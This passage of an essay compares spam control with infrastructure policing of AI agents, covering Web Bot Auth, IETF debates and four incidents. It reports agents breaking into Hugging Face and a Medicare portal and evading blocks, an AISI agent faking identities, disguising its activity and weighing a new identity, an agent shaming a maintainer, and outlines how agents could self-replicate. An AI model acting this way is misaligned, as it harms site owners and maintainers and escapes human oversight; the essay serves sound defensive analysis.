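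A published policy would also be less effective on the web than in email. Every email has a From line with a domain that the receiver can look up, but a web request need not name anyone, and people's browsers do not sign their requests. A policy could therefore stop a criminal from passing off his agent as a well-known one, but he could still make it look like an ordinary browser.

Agent operators get no equivalent of DMARC's summary reports, which alert a bank to forgeries it never sees. A site can return an error code to request a signature or to indicate that a signature has come up too often, but the code goes to the agent and covers only that request. If someone steals the key of agent.example, the company may find out only when a site owner complains.

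There is no shared blocklist either, and the engineers drafting the standard will not create one. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes from their working group's scope both tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots and techniques for telling people apart from bots that do not sign their requests. Anyone else is free to publish a blocklist, and verified addresses would be more dependable to list than IP addresses.

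Cheap names would be a bigger problem for such a list than they are for email blocklists. A spammer has to pay for each new domain, but some forms of Signature-Agent accept a full web address, so one domain could provide thousands of identities at no extra cost. A blocklist could list the whole domain. But if the domain belonged to a platform that hosts agents for many companies, that would punish all of them for what one had done, as blocklists did when they listed shared mail servers.

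One proposal would at least let operators describe their agents. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, set out a format for an "agent card", a file that an operator publishes on its website. A card for Ben's assistant might read:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/card",
  "client_name": "Fare Finder",
  "contacts": ["mailto:help@agent.example"],
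  "jwks_uri": "https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "price comparison",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

A "fetcher" makes each request for a user, whereas a "crawler" scans sites by itself. The next two entries give the assistant's purpose and a promise to obey robots.txt, the file where a site lists pages it wants bots to avoid. The last entry gives the assistant's normal rate of 10 requests a second and its maximum of 100. The card also includes an address where the site can send complaints, a small step towards the reports that email has.

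Operators supply all of this information about themselves, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites to treat it as verified behaviour. The claims can still be useful because a site can test some of them. If an operator promises that its verified agent will send at most 100 requests a second and the agent sends 500, the site can point to a specific broken promise, which is better grounds for a block than general suspicion.

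The same draft describes a registry, a plain list of the addresses of cards or key directories. Anyone can publish one, openly or for selected customers, and notify sites when they add or remove an entry. A site might use a registry as a list of agents to admit. A registry has no standard way to record how an agent has behaved, whereas a blocklist can return a code for each kind of offence.

Another draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), has a different goal. It proposes a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how much each kind sends, without tying a request to a particular sender. Its aim is similar to that of Friedman and Resnick's certified pseudonyms, which hold cheats to account without revealing who they are. *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, announces a related initiative with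 Cloudflare and other browser makers to deal with abusive bots while keeping the web "anonymous by default".

### An unfinished standard with early users

The IETF announced the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025). Its charter covers bots that visit websites meant for people, including search crawlers, web archives and AI agents acting for a user. It excludes interfaces built for software, where a program usually needs an account anyway, and direct exchanges between agents.

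The group has moved more slowly than planned. Its charter set April 2026 as the date for submitting the protocol for approval, but that month the group held an extra meeting with the purpose of the standard back on the agenda (IETF slides, 2026). The July agenda had 40 minutes each for signed requests and the anonymous alternative (IETF, 2026).

On 1 September 2026 the group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major, according to the history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal, and the IETF may never approve it. The card and registry draft remains the work of three individuals. Its fourth revision, from 27 October, still cites the September version of the protocol, but says in one place that the protocol forbids something it now allows. Several passages are marked "TODO",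 including the one on the format sites could use to tell an agent to slow down.

Companies have started using signatures without waiting for the standard to be approved. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser. Cloudflare started checking signatures for the websites it protects. Amazon's cloud business added signing to a browser it rents to agent developers, and signature checking to a firewall it sells to website owners. Google's clearest contribution is to the standard itself, since Major works at Google. The IETF (2025) agenda for July of that year also listed staff from Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI to present use cases, though presenting a use case doesn't show that a company signs its agents' requests.

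This is a small group of large companies, and some of them gain on both sides. Cloudflare employs Meunier and Guerreiro, and a firm that checks signatures for many sites would be well placed to decide which agents those sites admit. Small sites may prefer to leave the checking to such a firm, much as organisations handed their email filtering to a few large providers.

### What is the identity for?

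At the group's first meeting after its formation, in Montréal on 4 November 2025, several engineers objected to the draft documents and asked the group to agree on the problem first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The chairs dropped the planned detailed sessions on the proposals and returned to discussing the background.

The participants had different problems in mind. Martin Thomson thought the standard was about reputation and offering some bots better service. Eric Rescorla thought the internet exists for its users, and he did not care what happened to the bots. He wanted to protect anonymous browsing, and suggested the group ask how to shield sites from heavy traffic instead of how to tell particular bots apart. A site might then need to know only how much traffic a client was sending.

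John Levine said that the discussion felt very similar to email's problems with spam. He said that email reputation was imperfect but had had three decades to evolve, and that the group should also study the bad ideas considered along the way. Domain reputation became useful only after receivers had collected years of evidence about how domains behaved, and agents have no such record yet.

Alissa Cooper asked whether sites cared about a bot's identity itself or were using it as a stand-in for behaviour, and she thought it was a poor one. Gmail's early scores suggest a partial answer, since a verified name let Google judge a sender by its past behaviour. Her doubt is stronger when a site has no such history and only admits the names it recognises. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the case for the standard, acknowledged a related risk that reputations built up over time could concentrate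 the market in a few bots.

Daniel Gillmor gave the example that worried people most. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, might send a bot to check what price a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or turn it away. Samuel Schlesinger found the case very compelling and said helping a site block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

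The example also differs from email because a shop that blocks a price checker does so for its own benefit, and its customers may never know what they missed. Ben's mailbox provider filters mail for Ben, who will complain or leave if he loses messages he wants. Email had similar disputes, such as the Republican National Committee's case against Google, but Google's motive was in doubt, while a shop has an obvious motive for blocking a rival's price checker.

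Cooper expected commercial operators to manage under any rules and urged the group to focus on well-meaning independents with few resources. Gillmor then objected that if abusive bots and websites keep trying to outwit each other anyway, the standard's only lasting effect may be a fast lane for operators with money. By the end of the meeting, co-chair David Schinazi conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

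### The gatekeeping objection

Slides from the same meeting, published by the IETF, predicted that sites would use signatures to block their "opponents". For example, Walmart could block Amazon, and the social network X could block a group that monitors online hate. The slides compared the result to the loss of net neutrality, with privileged clients on a "superhighway" and higher costs for everyone else.

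In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to cryptographic identification of bots, saying it would let sites block competitors, dissidents and anyone who had not paid. EFF accepts that AI bots can slow a site down or knock it offline, and it calls protection from overly aggressive bots a positive goal. But a site that admits only bots on an approved list can charge for a place on it. EFF fears that researchers, archivists and start-ups could not afford the fee, and that websites would gain a veto over journalism, accessibility tools for disabled people and investigations into discrimination.

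Supporters of the standard have several answers. Meunier admitted in Montréal that the draft had jumped to a solution, but said he also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. A key pair costs far less than a dedicated block of IP addresses, so signing could help a small operator that sites now refuse because of other customers on the same rented machine. Signing is also voluntary. Meunier and Major tell operators who want to stay unidentified that this is the wrong protocol for them, and say the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. The charter commits the group to addressing the standard's effects on the openness of the web.

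Fenollosa and other owners of small mail servers suffered from this kind of guilt by association, which supports the point about cost. But signing may not stay voluntary, because websites will decide whether to require it, and Meunier and Major have no more power over them than the designers of DMARC had over mail receivers. DKIM was also voluntary until the largest mailbox providers began to require it from bulk senders.

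EFF's argument has a weak spot too, because a site determined to keep out archivists does not need Web Bot Auth. Sites can already block by IP address, demand a login or set puzzles, and the Montréal slides listed Akamai, TollBit and Skyfire as selling ways to charge crawlers. The standard would make an approved list easier to run and harder to evade. A journalist's bot that passes for an ordinary browser today could still do so, unless sites began to treat every unsigned visitor as a suspect, a change that would also burden people who browse anonymously.

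### Legal identities, certificates and separate channels

Web Bot Auth identifies a web address. In their paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues propose systems that would give a site more information or more control. Four of these systems are directly relevant to policing, and each has limits, some of which Chan and colleagues discuss.

Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a legally recognised person or company. If Ben's assistant tried to book a block of 40 seats, the railway could require proof, perhaps from Ben's bank, that a real, identifiable customer is responsible for the booking. If Ben never paid, the railway would know whom to pursue. Identity binding would also prevent a banned customer from returning the next day with a new domain, because the ban would apply to his legal identity.

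That only helps if the identity is genuine and a court can reach the person. Criminals steal identities, and a fraudster in a country that does not cooperate may not mind if his victim learns his name. The checker can also be careless, as when a telephone carrier vouches for a caller it has hardly checked. Honest users would lose some privacy, and people without accepted documents could lose access. Moving a large sum of money might justify such a check, but looking up a fare probably doesn't.

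Certification would let a third party vouch for a property of the agent itself. A certificate might state that the assistant cannot spend more than £100 without asking its user, or that it passed a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The spending limit is easier to verify, because an inspector can examine the payment system that enforces it. A behavioural test covers only the situations the testers tried. The operator may also change the model or its instructions after the test, so the site would need evidence that the agent visiting it is the one that passed, which is particularly difficult with open-weight models.

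An agent ID is an identifier for a particular agent, to which others can attach information such as its certificates, its operator or a record of past incidents. It could distinguish one running copy of Ben's assistant from a million others. The railway could then block a misbehaving copy and keep serving the rest, much as a newsletter company can close one spammer's account. But if a new copy gets a clean ID, a bad record lasts only as long as the copy does. The record has to be tied to the user or the operator to have much effect, and an ID tied to a user across many sites also reveals which sites that user has visited.

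Agent channels would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. The railway could give agents their own web address or software interface, with its own limits. If a faulty assistant began making thousands of bookings a minute, the railway could slow or close that channel while people continued to buy tickets as usual.

The difficulty is getting agents to use their own channel. An agent that can operate an ordinary browser can use the public site instead. To keep it out, the site would have to tell unsigned bots from people, a task that the Web Bot Auth charter leaves out. The railway could attract agents to their own channel by making it faster or more reliable than the public site, but it would then have to decide who could use it.

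## Where does the comparison with spam hold, and where does it fail?

Receivers managed to contain spam partly because of six conditions, most of which they did not create:

1. Mail enters by one recognisable route, so the receiver knows where to put its checks.
2. Receivers can refuse senders they cannot identify, because an honest organisation can identify itself fairly easily.
3. Receivers or their users bear the harm, so receivers want to filter.
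4. Abuse needs volume. Hardly anyone answers spam, so spammers have to send a great deal of it.
5. A good name is slow to earn.
6. A miss is cheap. A spam message that reaches an inbox usually costs its reader a few seconds.

Mail filters have done little to stop targeted payment fraud, which needs few messages and can cost a company more than $100,000 when one gets through. This suggests that filtering works against spam partly because spammers need high volume and each missed message does little harm. Harmful agents meet some of these conditions but not others.

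### Four incidents with known operators

Four incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 help to test the comparison, because the operators are known and the dates are fairly clear.

| Incident | Who noticed | When the affected party learned who ran the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email to Rob Pike, 25 December 2025 | The recipient | At once, from the message |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, peak on 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | By 21 July |
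| Entry to an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September |
| False identities on GitHub, 25–28 July 2026 | AISI, whose agents they were | When AISI told GitHub |

Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an unsolicited thank-you email signed "Claude Opus 4.5". It came from an agent in AI Village, a project in which a non-profit called Sage gives agents computers and open-ended goals. That day's goal was random acts of kindness. The email was sent from the project's domain and gave the project's web address. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the agent's steps from public logs by the next day.

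Email's checks would not have stopped this message. The agent wrote it in ordinary Gmail from a paid Google account, so it probably passed them all. The project also sent far too little mail to reach Google's bulk-sender threshold of 5,000 messages a day. In one two-week period that year, four of its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists, or roughly 21 a day.

The genuine sender address did help afterwards, because people knew where to complain. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, responded that it had told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison at first thought closing the agents' email accounts would be a better remedy, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

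Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a much more serious incident. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its own monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff removed the attacker without knowing who it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that the attack came from its own agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing.

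Checking the sender would have made little difference here. The agents got in with a malicious dataset and worked from many short-lived machines, so a list of bad addresses would have been out of date almost immediately. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used other people's accounts at four other services, one of them as a relay. Anyone who traced that relay would have reached the account's owner, not OpenAI. Hugging Face caught the agents with software that looks for unusual activity inside its network, a method closer to a content filter than to DMARC.

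In the Medicare incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day later, 84 days after the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had detected nothing. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

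OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI began that review partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face had also failed to notice its intruder, the breach might still be unknown.

A signed request could have left OpenAI's name in the portal's logs, but someone would still have had to check them. The agent needed no account or password because it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting form. Fixing that form would have stopped any visitor from doing the same thing, whether or not their requests were signed.

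The last incident took place during a hacking exercise at the British government's AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

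Email's methods might have helped most here, because the invented people had no history. A rule that gave new accounts little weight would have discounted their support for the code. AISI credits human vigilance instead, and warns that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases.

### Many ways in

An email has to arrive at the recipient's mail server, but an agent can reach its target in many ways. In these four incidents, agents used Gmail, GitHub, a file-transfer service, Tor, a dataset upload and a public reporting form. OpenAI's agents also used websites for sharing snippets of text and taking screenshots. Each service's operator saw only the activity that passed through that service.

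Any one service is in much the same position as a mail server. An agent that wants a seat from trains.example has to go through the railway's website, its booking software or somebody who resells its tickets, and the railway can put checks on the first two. But email receivers could all use the same checks because all mail servers use SMTP, whereas a check designed for web requests does nothing about a malicious dataset. An agent that one service turns away can also try another.

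### An unsigned request does not identify a suspect

Gmail can reject unauthenticated mail without losing much that its users want, because honest senders can easily comply. An organisation's administrator sets up authentication once for everyone with an address there.

Many of a website's honest visitors are people, and their browsers do not sign their requests. They can usually read a newspaper, compare fares or look up the symptoms of a disease without telling the site who they are.

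An agent can use the same kind of browser as a person. AI Village's agents look at screenshots, choose a button, and use software to move the mouse and type. An agent sent the message to Pike through Gmail's ordinary web page, as a human user would have. An unsigned request to a site may therefore come from a harmful agent, a harmless agent whose operator has not adopted signatures, or a person like Ana looking for a train.

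Imperva estimated that malicious bots made up 37 per cent of web traffic in 2024, other bots 14 per cent and people 49 per cent. If all the other bots signed their requests but malicious bots and people did not, people would account for 49 of the remaining 86 percentage points, or 57 per cent of unsigned traffic. By this rough estimate, a site that refused all unsigned requests would turn away more human traffic than malicious traffic. Imperva has a commercial reason to overstate the bots' share, so the human share could be higher.

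Sites could require everyone to log in, but this would end anonymous browsing, including price checks by groups like Consumer Reports. It also would not reliably separate people from agents, because a user can let an assistant use a browser that is already logged in, and a criminal's agent can use a stolen account.

The line between a person and a bot is unclear. When Nottingham presented the case for Web Bot Auth in Montréal, Aaron Parecki asked whether "bot" was too poorly defined and whether the work should cover only crawlers. David Schinazi replied that most cases involved crawlers but the charter also covered agents. If Ben's assistant fills in one form for him, from his computer and under his name, a site has little reason to treat it differently from a form he filled in himself.

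A more practical approach is to demand more identification for riskier actions. Many sites already let anybody read their pages but require a verified account to post a review, move money or change a record. For those actions, a site can refuse unidentified visitors about as easily as Gmail refuses unauthenticated mail.

The Medicare breach shows the limits of this approach. The agent got in through a public form that required no login, so no rule about who may log in would have protected it. Leaving the public part of a site open is safe only if the software behind it is sound.

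A site can also judge visitors by what they do, without knowing who they are. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the portal had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks". A site could slow down or cut off any visitor that keeps probing after a refusal. This is probably the closest substitute for sender authentication on an anonymous site, but it works only if the visitor does something suspicious before doing something harmful and the site reacts in time.

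### When the harm falls on someone else

A mailbox provider that lets spam through annoys its users, who may leave. Services that agents break into have a similar incentive to protect themselves, but the Medicare breach shows that a service with this incentive may still be unable to detect an intruder.

A service has less incentive to police agents when the harm falls on someone else. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The services the agent used lost little by carrying the article, and Shambaugh controlled none of them.

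The service whose account OpenAI's agents used as a relay was in a similar position to the owner of an open mail relay, since the main damage occurred elsewhere, at Hugging Face. Blocklists gave owners of open mail relays a reason to act, but services that harbour harmful agents face no comparable shared penalty.

### Harm without volume

The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign needed almost 350 million messages to produce 28 attempted purchases. Spam on that scale gives receivers a lot of evidence, even when it comes from thousands of machines. Some abuse by agents also needs volume, including mass account creation, overloading a website and sending spam. Limits on how much each visitor can do should work reasonably well against all of these.

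The Hugging Face intrusion was noisy too, leaving more than 17,000 events in the company's records. Hugging Face's software detected it by connecting signals that might each have looked minor. A more patient attacker could spread the same steps over a longer period.

The other incidents involved much less activity. One agent entered the Medicare portal early one morning, and one agent at AISI targeted a single maintainer. Rate limits can contain bulk abuse by agents, but a limit of 100 requests a second, or even 100 an hour, may not stop an agent that needs only one well-chosen request.

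### Names that agents can invent or borrow

A new email domain starts with little trust. New accounts on other services can and should start the same way, because otherwise an agent could escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. When someone publicly challenged the code of the agent in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts this kind of identity change when names are easy to replace.

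Making new accounts wait would make such tricks harder, but perhaps not by much. An agent could make small, useful contributions under 20 names for six months before misusing them. A human fraudster would find this tedious, whereas an agent's operator would pay only for computing time. Waiting periods work better against criminals who want money quickly.

Agents can also use accounts whose reputation others built, so an account's age is useful evidence only while its original owner controls it. OpenAI's agents took over accounts at other services and used stolen credentials at Hugging Face itself. At AISI, one agent left GitHub accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts.

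The hardest case for a reputation system is an operator that deserves its good reputation. If sites had kept lists of trusted agent operators in early 2026, OpenAI would surely have been on most of them. Its agents then broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, though no one at the company had told them to. A company's past conduct is a fair guide to its intentions, but a poorer guide to what a new model will do when it meets an obstacle. A mailing company's reputation also covers many customers, but its software does not normally attack recipients on its own.

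### The arithmetic of misses

Google claims that Gmail lets through 0.1 per cent of spam. At that rate, a million out of a billion spam messages would reach inboxes. If each wasted ten seconds of someone's time, the total loss would be about 2,800 hours, spread across so many people that hardly anybody would notice.

Suppose instead that agents make 1,000 attempts at something grave, such as disabling a hospital's computers, and that the leak rate is again 0.1 per cent. If the attempts are independent, then:

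```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − leak rate)^attempts
                               = 1 − 0.999^1000
                               ≈ 63%
```

At Gmail's claimed leak rate of about 0.1 per cent, at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To keep the chance of any success down to 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, defenders would need a leak rate of about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of Gmail's. A filter that is excellent for email would therefore be a poor defence where a single success would be a disaster.

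Attempts are independent if the result of one does not change the odds of another, as with rolls of a die. Assuming independence is often a mistake. The table still assumes 1,000 attempts and an initial leak rate of 0.1 per cent, but varies how the attempts are related. The learning rates are invented.

| Relationship between attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
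|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 |
| Identical, so all succeed or all fail | 0.1% | 1 |
| Attackers learn, and the leak rate doubles after every 200 attempts | 99.8% | 6.2 |
| Defenders learn, and the leak rate halves after every 200 attempts | 32% | 0.4 |

If 1,000 copies of an agent try the same trick on the same software and the first one fails, the rest will probably fail too. This correlation makes disaster much less likely than if the attempts were independent, but if the trick works, it works everywhere. The average number of successes is the same in both cases.

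Agents that share what they learn are more worrying. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the logs of OpenAI's agents and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini, one agent found a way to make the server return unrelated files, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

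AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, but nobody can use this 8 per cent rate to predict how often agents will misbehave elsewhere. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The runs also involved seven models under unusual conditions, with some safety filters switched off and access to the internet.

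Defenders also learn from attacks. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used and replaced the affected credentials, so the same attack should not work there again. Other companies benefit only if they hear about the flaws and make the same repairs before someone attacks them.

A serious attack may also have to pass several checks. If three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of attempts, 0.1 per cent get through all three. The agent at AISI used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions, but still could not persuade the maintainer. Several mediocre checks can therefore stop as many attacks as one very good one, provided that no single weakness defeats them all.

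Many harms from agents are small or reversible. A railway can cancel a false booking, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. The comparison with spam holds for these harms because failing to catch one does little lasting damage. The calculation is alarming only for harms that are both severe and hard to undo.

### When nobody knows the operator

In all four incidents, the operator had records of its agents' actions and eventually explained what had happened. This sample may be biased, since an intrusion by an operator who keeps no records is less likely to become known. Keeping records also does not guarantee a quick response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

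Hugging Face removed the intruder without knowing who operated it, just as a mail server can refuse spam without finding the spammer. But the operator's identity mattered afterwards. OpenAI could shut down the model behind the attack, search its records for other victims and warn them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. If the operator is unknown, the agent may go on to another target, and its earlier victims may never find out.

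The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed responsibility for the agent MJ Rathbun, which was still active on GitHub. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh still did not learn the operator's name.

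The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that "no one company had the full picture" of what it was doing. The operator later deleted the machines it ran on, which probably destroyed much of the evidence. If he had used an open-weight model on his own computer, no model provider would have seen any of the agent's activity.

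GitHub could have closed the agent's account, but its operator could have opened another. A signature on the agent's requests would have led to a domain, whose owner might also have been anonymous. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded to the Medicare breach by urging policymakers to enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That is sensible advice when the operator is a known company such as OpenAI, but prosecutors have no one to charge if they can't identify the operator.

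### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that spreads by itself might have no operator at all. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers this risk for agents built on OpenClaw, the free program that also ran MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw connects a language model to other software so that it can carry out long tasks. What distinguishes one such agent from another is a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes, far smaller than the model. To copy itself, an agent would:

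1. rent a server or sign up for a free one;
2. install OpenClaw on it;
3. copy its text files across, which takes about a second;
4. start the new copy, which uses a language model over the internet.

The essay's author thought that models could already manage the technical steps, but did not claim that such agents were spreading out of control. The copies would still need a server, a model and, eventually, money. Each normally comes from a service that could refuse to provide it, so infrastructure policing looks promising here.

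| Service | What it could do | How the agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Shut down the server | Move to another free host, a hidden one or a network of many people's machines |
| Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests | Disguise them, switch provider or use an open-weight model |
| Payment company | Close its cards and accounts | Use cryptocurrency or free services |

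Someone has to notice the agent before any of them can act. A copy that does nothing conspicuous looks like any other web application that uses a language model. People may also help agents spread, for profit or because they like the idea. The creator of one project reportedly wanted to release such agents deliberately.

Closing payment accounts would probably work less well against self-spreading AI agents than it did against pharmacy spammers, who needed ordinary customers to pay by card. Such an agent could start on a free server with no income and later earn cryptocurrency. It is unclear how hard it would be to shut down a particular token.

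Model providers may have more power for now. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long periods in early 2026, so refusal by a few companies would have mattered a great deal. The essay predicted that more models, including open ones, would become capable of this. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so this advantage may not last long.

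Incomplete enforcement could also make the problem harder, because an agent can change its own text files, and copies that happen to avoid shutdown will survive to make more copies. The essay therefore recommends that companies prepare before such agents spread widely. It compares them to computer viruses and cites Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

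The essay suggests that hosting companies should look for servers that make frequent calls to language models, then check those servers for signs of danger. Finding them would be fairly easy, but many would be running legitimate products. Shutting them all down would cut off paying customers, and investigating each one first would give a dangerous agent more time to copy itself elsewhere.

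## Can policing through infrastructure replace control of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for putting most of the defences outside the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. One of their examples is email filtering.

### What the model cannot see

Their argument about phishing has four steps:

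1. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It might tell the reader that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link.
2. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model that writes the email never sees.
3. The model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including honest marketing.
4. Defences belong where criminals use the model's output. For phishing, the best ones are email scanners and blocklists of web addresses.

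The criminal does not have to trick the model into breaking its rules, so better refusal training would not stop him. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

They allow a few exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They originally included sexual images of real people made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudity, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

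AI agents weaken the second step. An agent that picks the victim, registers the domain, writes the email and collects the password has the whole fraud in its context. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that an attacker can divide the work into harmless-looking requests that only his own program connects. They also warned that giving a model enough personal data to judge its user's intentions would create new security risks.

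That answer works in the case of a careful criminal but less well for the Medicare breach, where no user had asked for a break-in and the agent had already run into the portal's blocks. A better-trained model might have stopped there. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

The 2025 essay goes further and also places the main defence against misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) outside the model. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough without alignment. The Hugging Face intrusion gives that objection some support, because OpenAI's agents had already misused accounts at several other services.

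### Complement or substitute?

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense on the model, while others belong on the system around it or in the setting where people use it. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The remaining disagreement is about where to look first, which is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on the model useless, and in 2025 they credited it with reducing harmful output and making things harder for casual offenders.

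A small calculation helps to separate two meanings of "complement". Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which would cause $100 of damage if it succeeded. These figures are invented:

| | Outside services stop nothing | Outside services stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses nothing | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Model refuses half | $50,000 | $5,000 |

Using both measures always gives the best result. But the model's refusals save $50,000 when nobody else is checking and only $5,000 when outside services already work well, so each measure partly substitutes for the other. Control of the model adds a great deal where no service can intervene, but little against a harm that services already catch reliably. The table may also overstate the value of refusals, because the people they deter are probably the least skilled, and the services would have caught their attempts anyway.

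Chan and colleagues describe a stronger connection, in which outside infrastructure makes an agent's internal safeguards more valuable. A certification system could warn others not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers warn about websites without an encrypted connection. An operator who removed the safeguards would then lose access to any service that detected the change.

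*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should combine measures even within their own work. It distinguishes between controlling the data a model learns from, changing the trained model, and placing guardrails on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each fails in its own ways when used alone.

### Adapting to AI that is already out

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adaptation, a broader category than infrastructure policing. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper compares this to adaptation in climate policy, which limits the damage from warming instead of cutting emissions.

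They divide the path from a model to its damage into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. A developer can intervene in the first two stages by changing the model or limiting who gets it. Adaptation covers the rest. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, then sells the stolen information to a foreign state. Spam control has a counterpart to each kind of measure:

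| Kind of adaptation | Against the phishing attack | In spam control |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make harmful use harder or costlier | Make staff contact details harder to find | Blocking port 25, closing merchant accounts |
| Defence: stop the use from causing its initial harm | Warn staff of suspicious emails, limit who can open sensitive files | Authentication, blocklists, content filters |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Keep some false documents on the company's servers | Freezing a fraudulent transfer |

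Outside services can carry out many of these measures, but not all. For example, a mailbox provider can't decide which employees may open a weapons design. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could offer a "rollback", which voids or undoes an agent's actions. They note that this would help even if few others adopted it, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it.

Bernardi and colleagues also regard adaptation as a complement to control of the model, but they expect that control to weaken as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Even if no developer ever published its model's weights, regulators who wanted to control everyone able to build such a model would have to supervise ever smaller developers, and someday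 perhaps individuals.

### Spam control was not left to receivers

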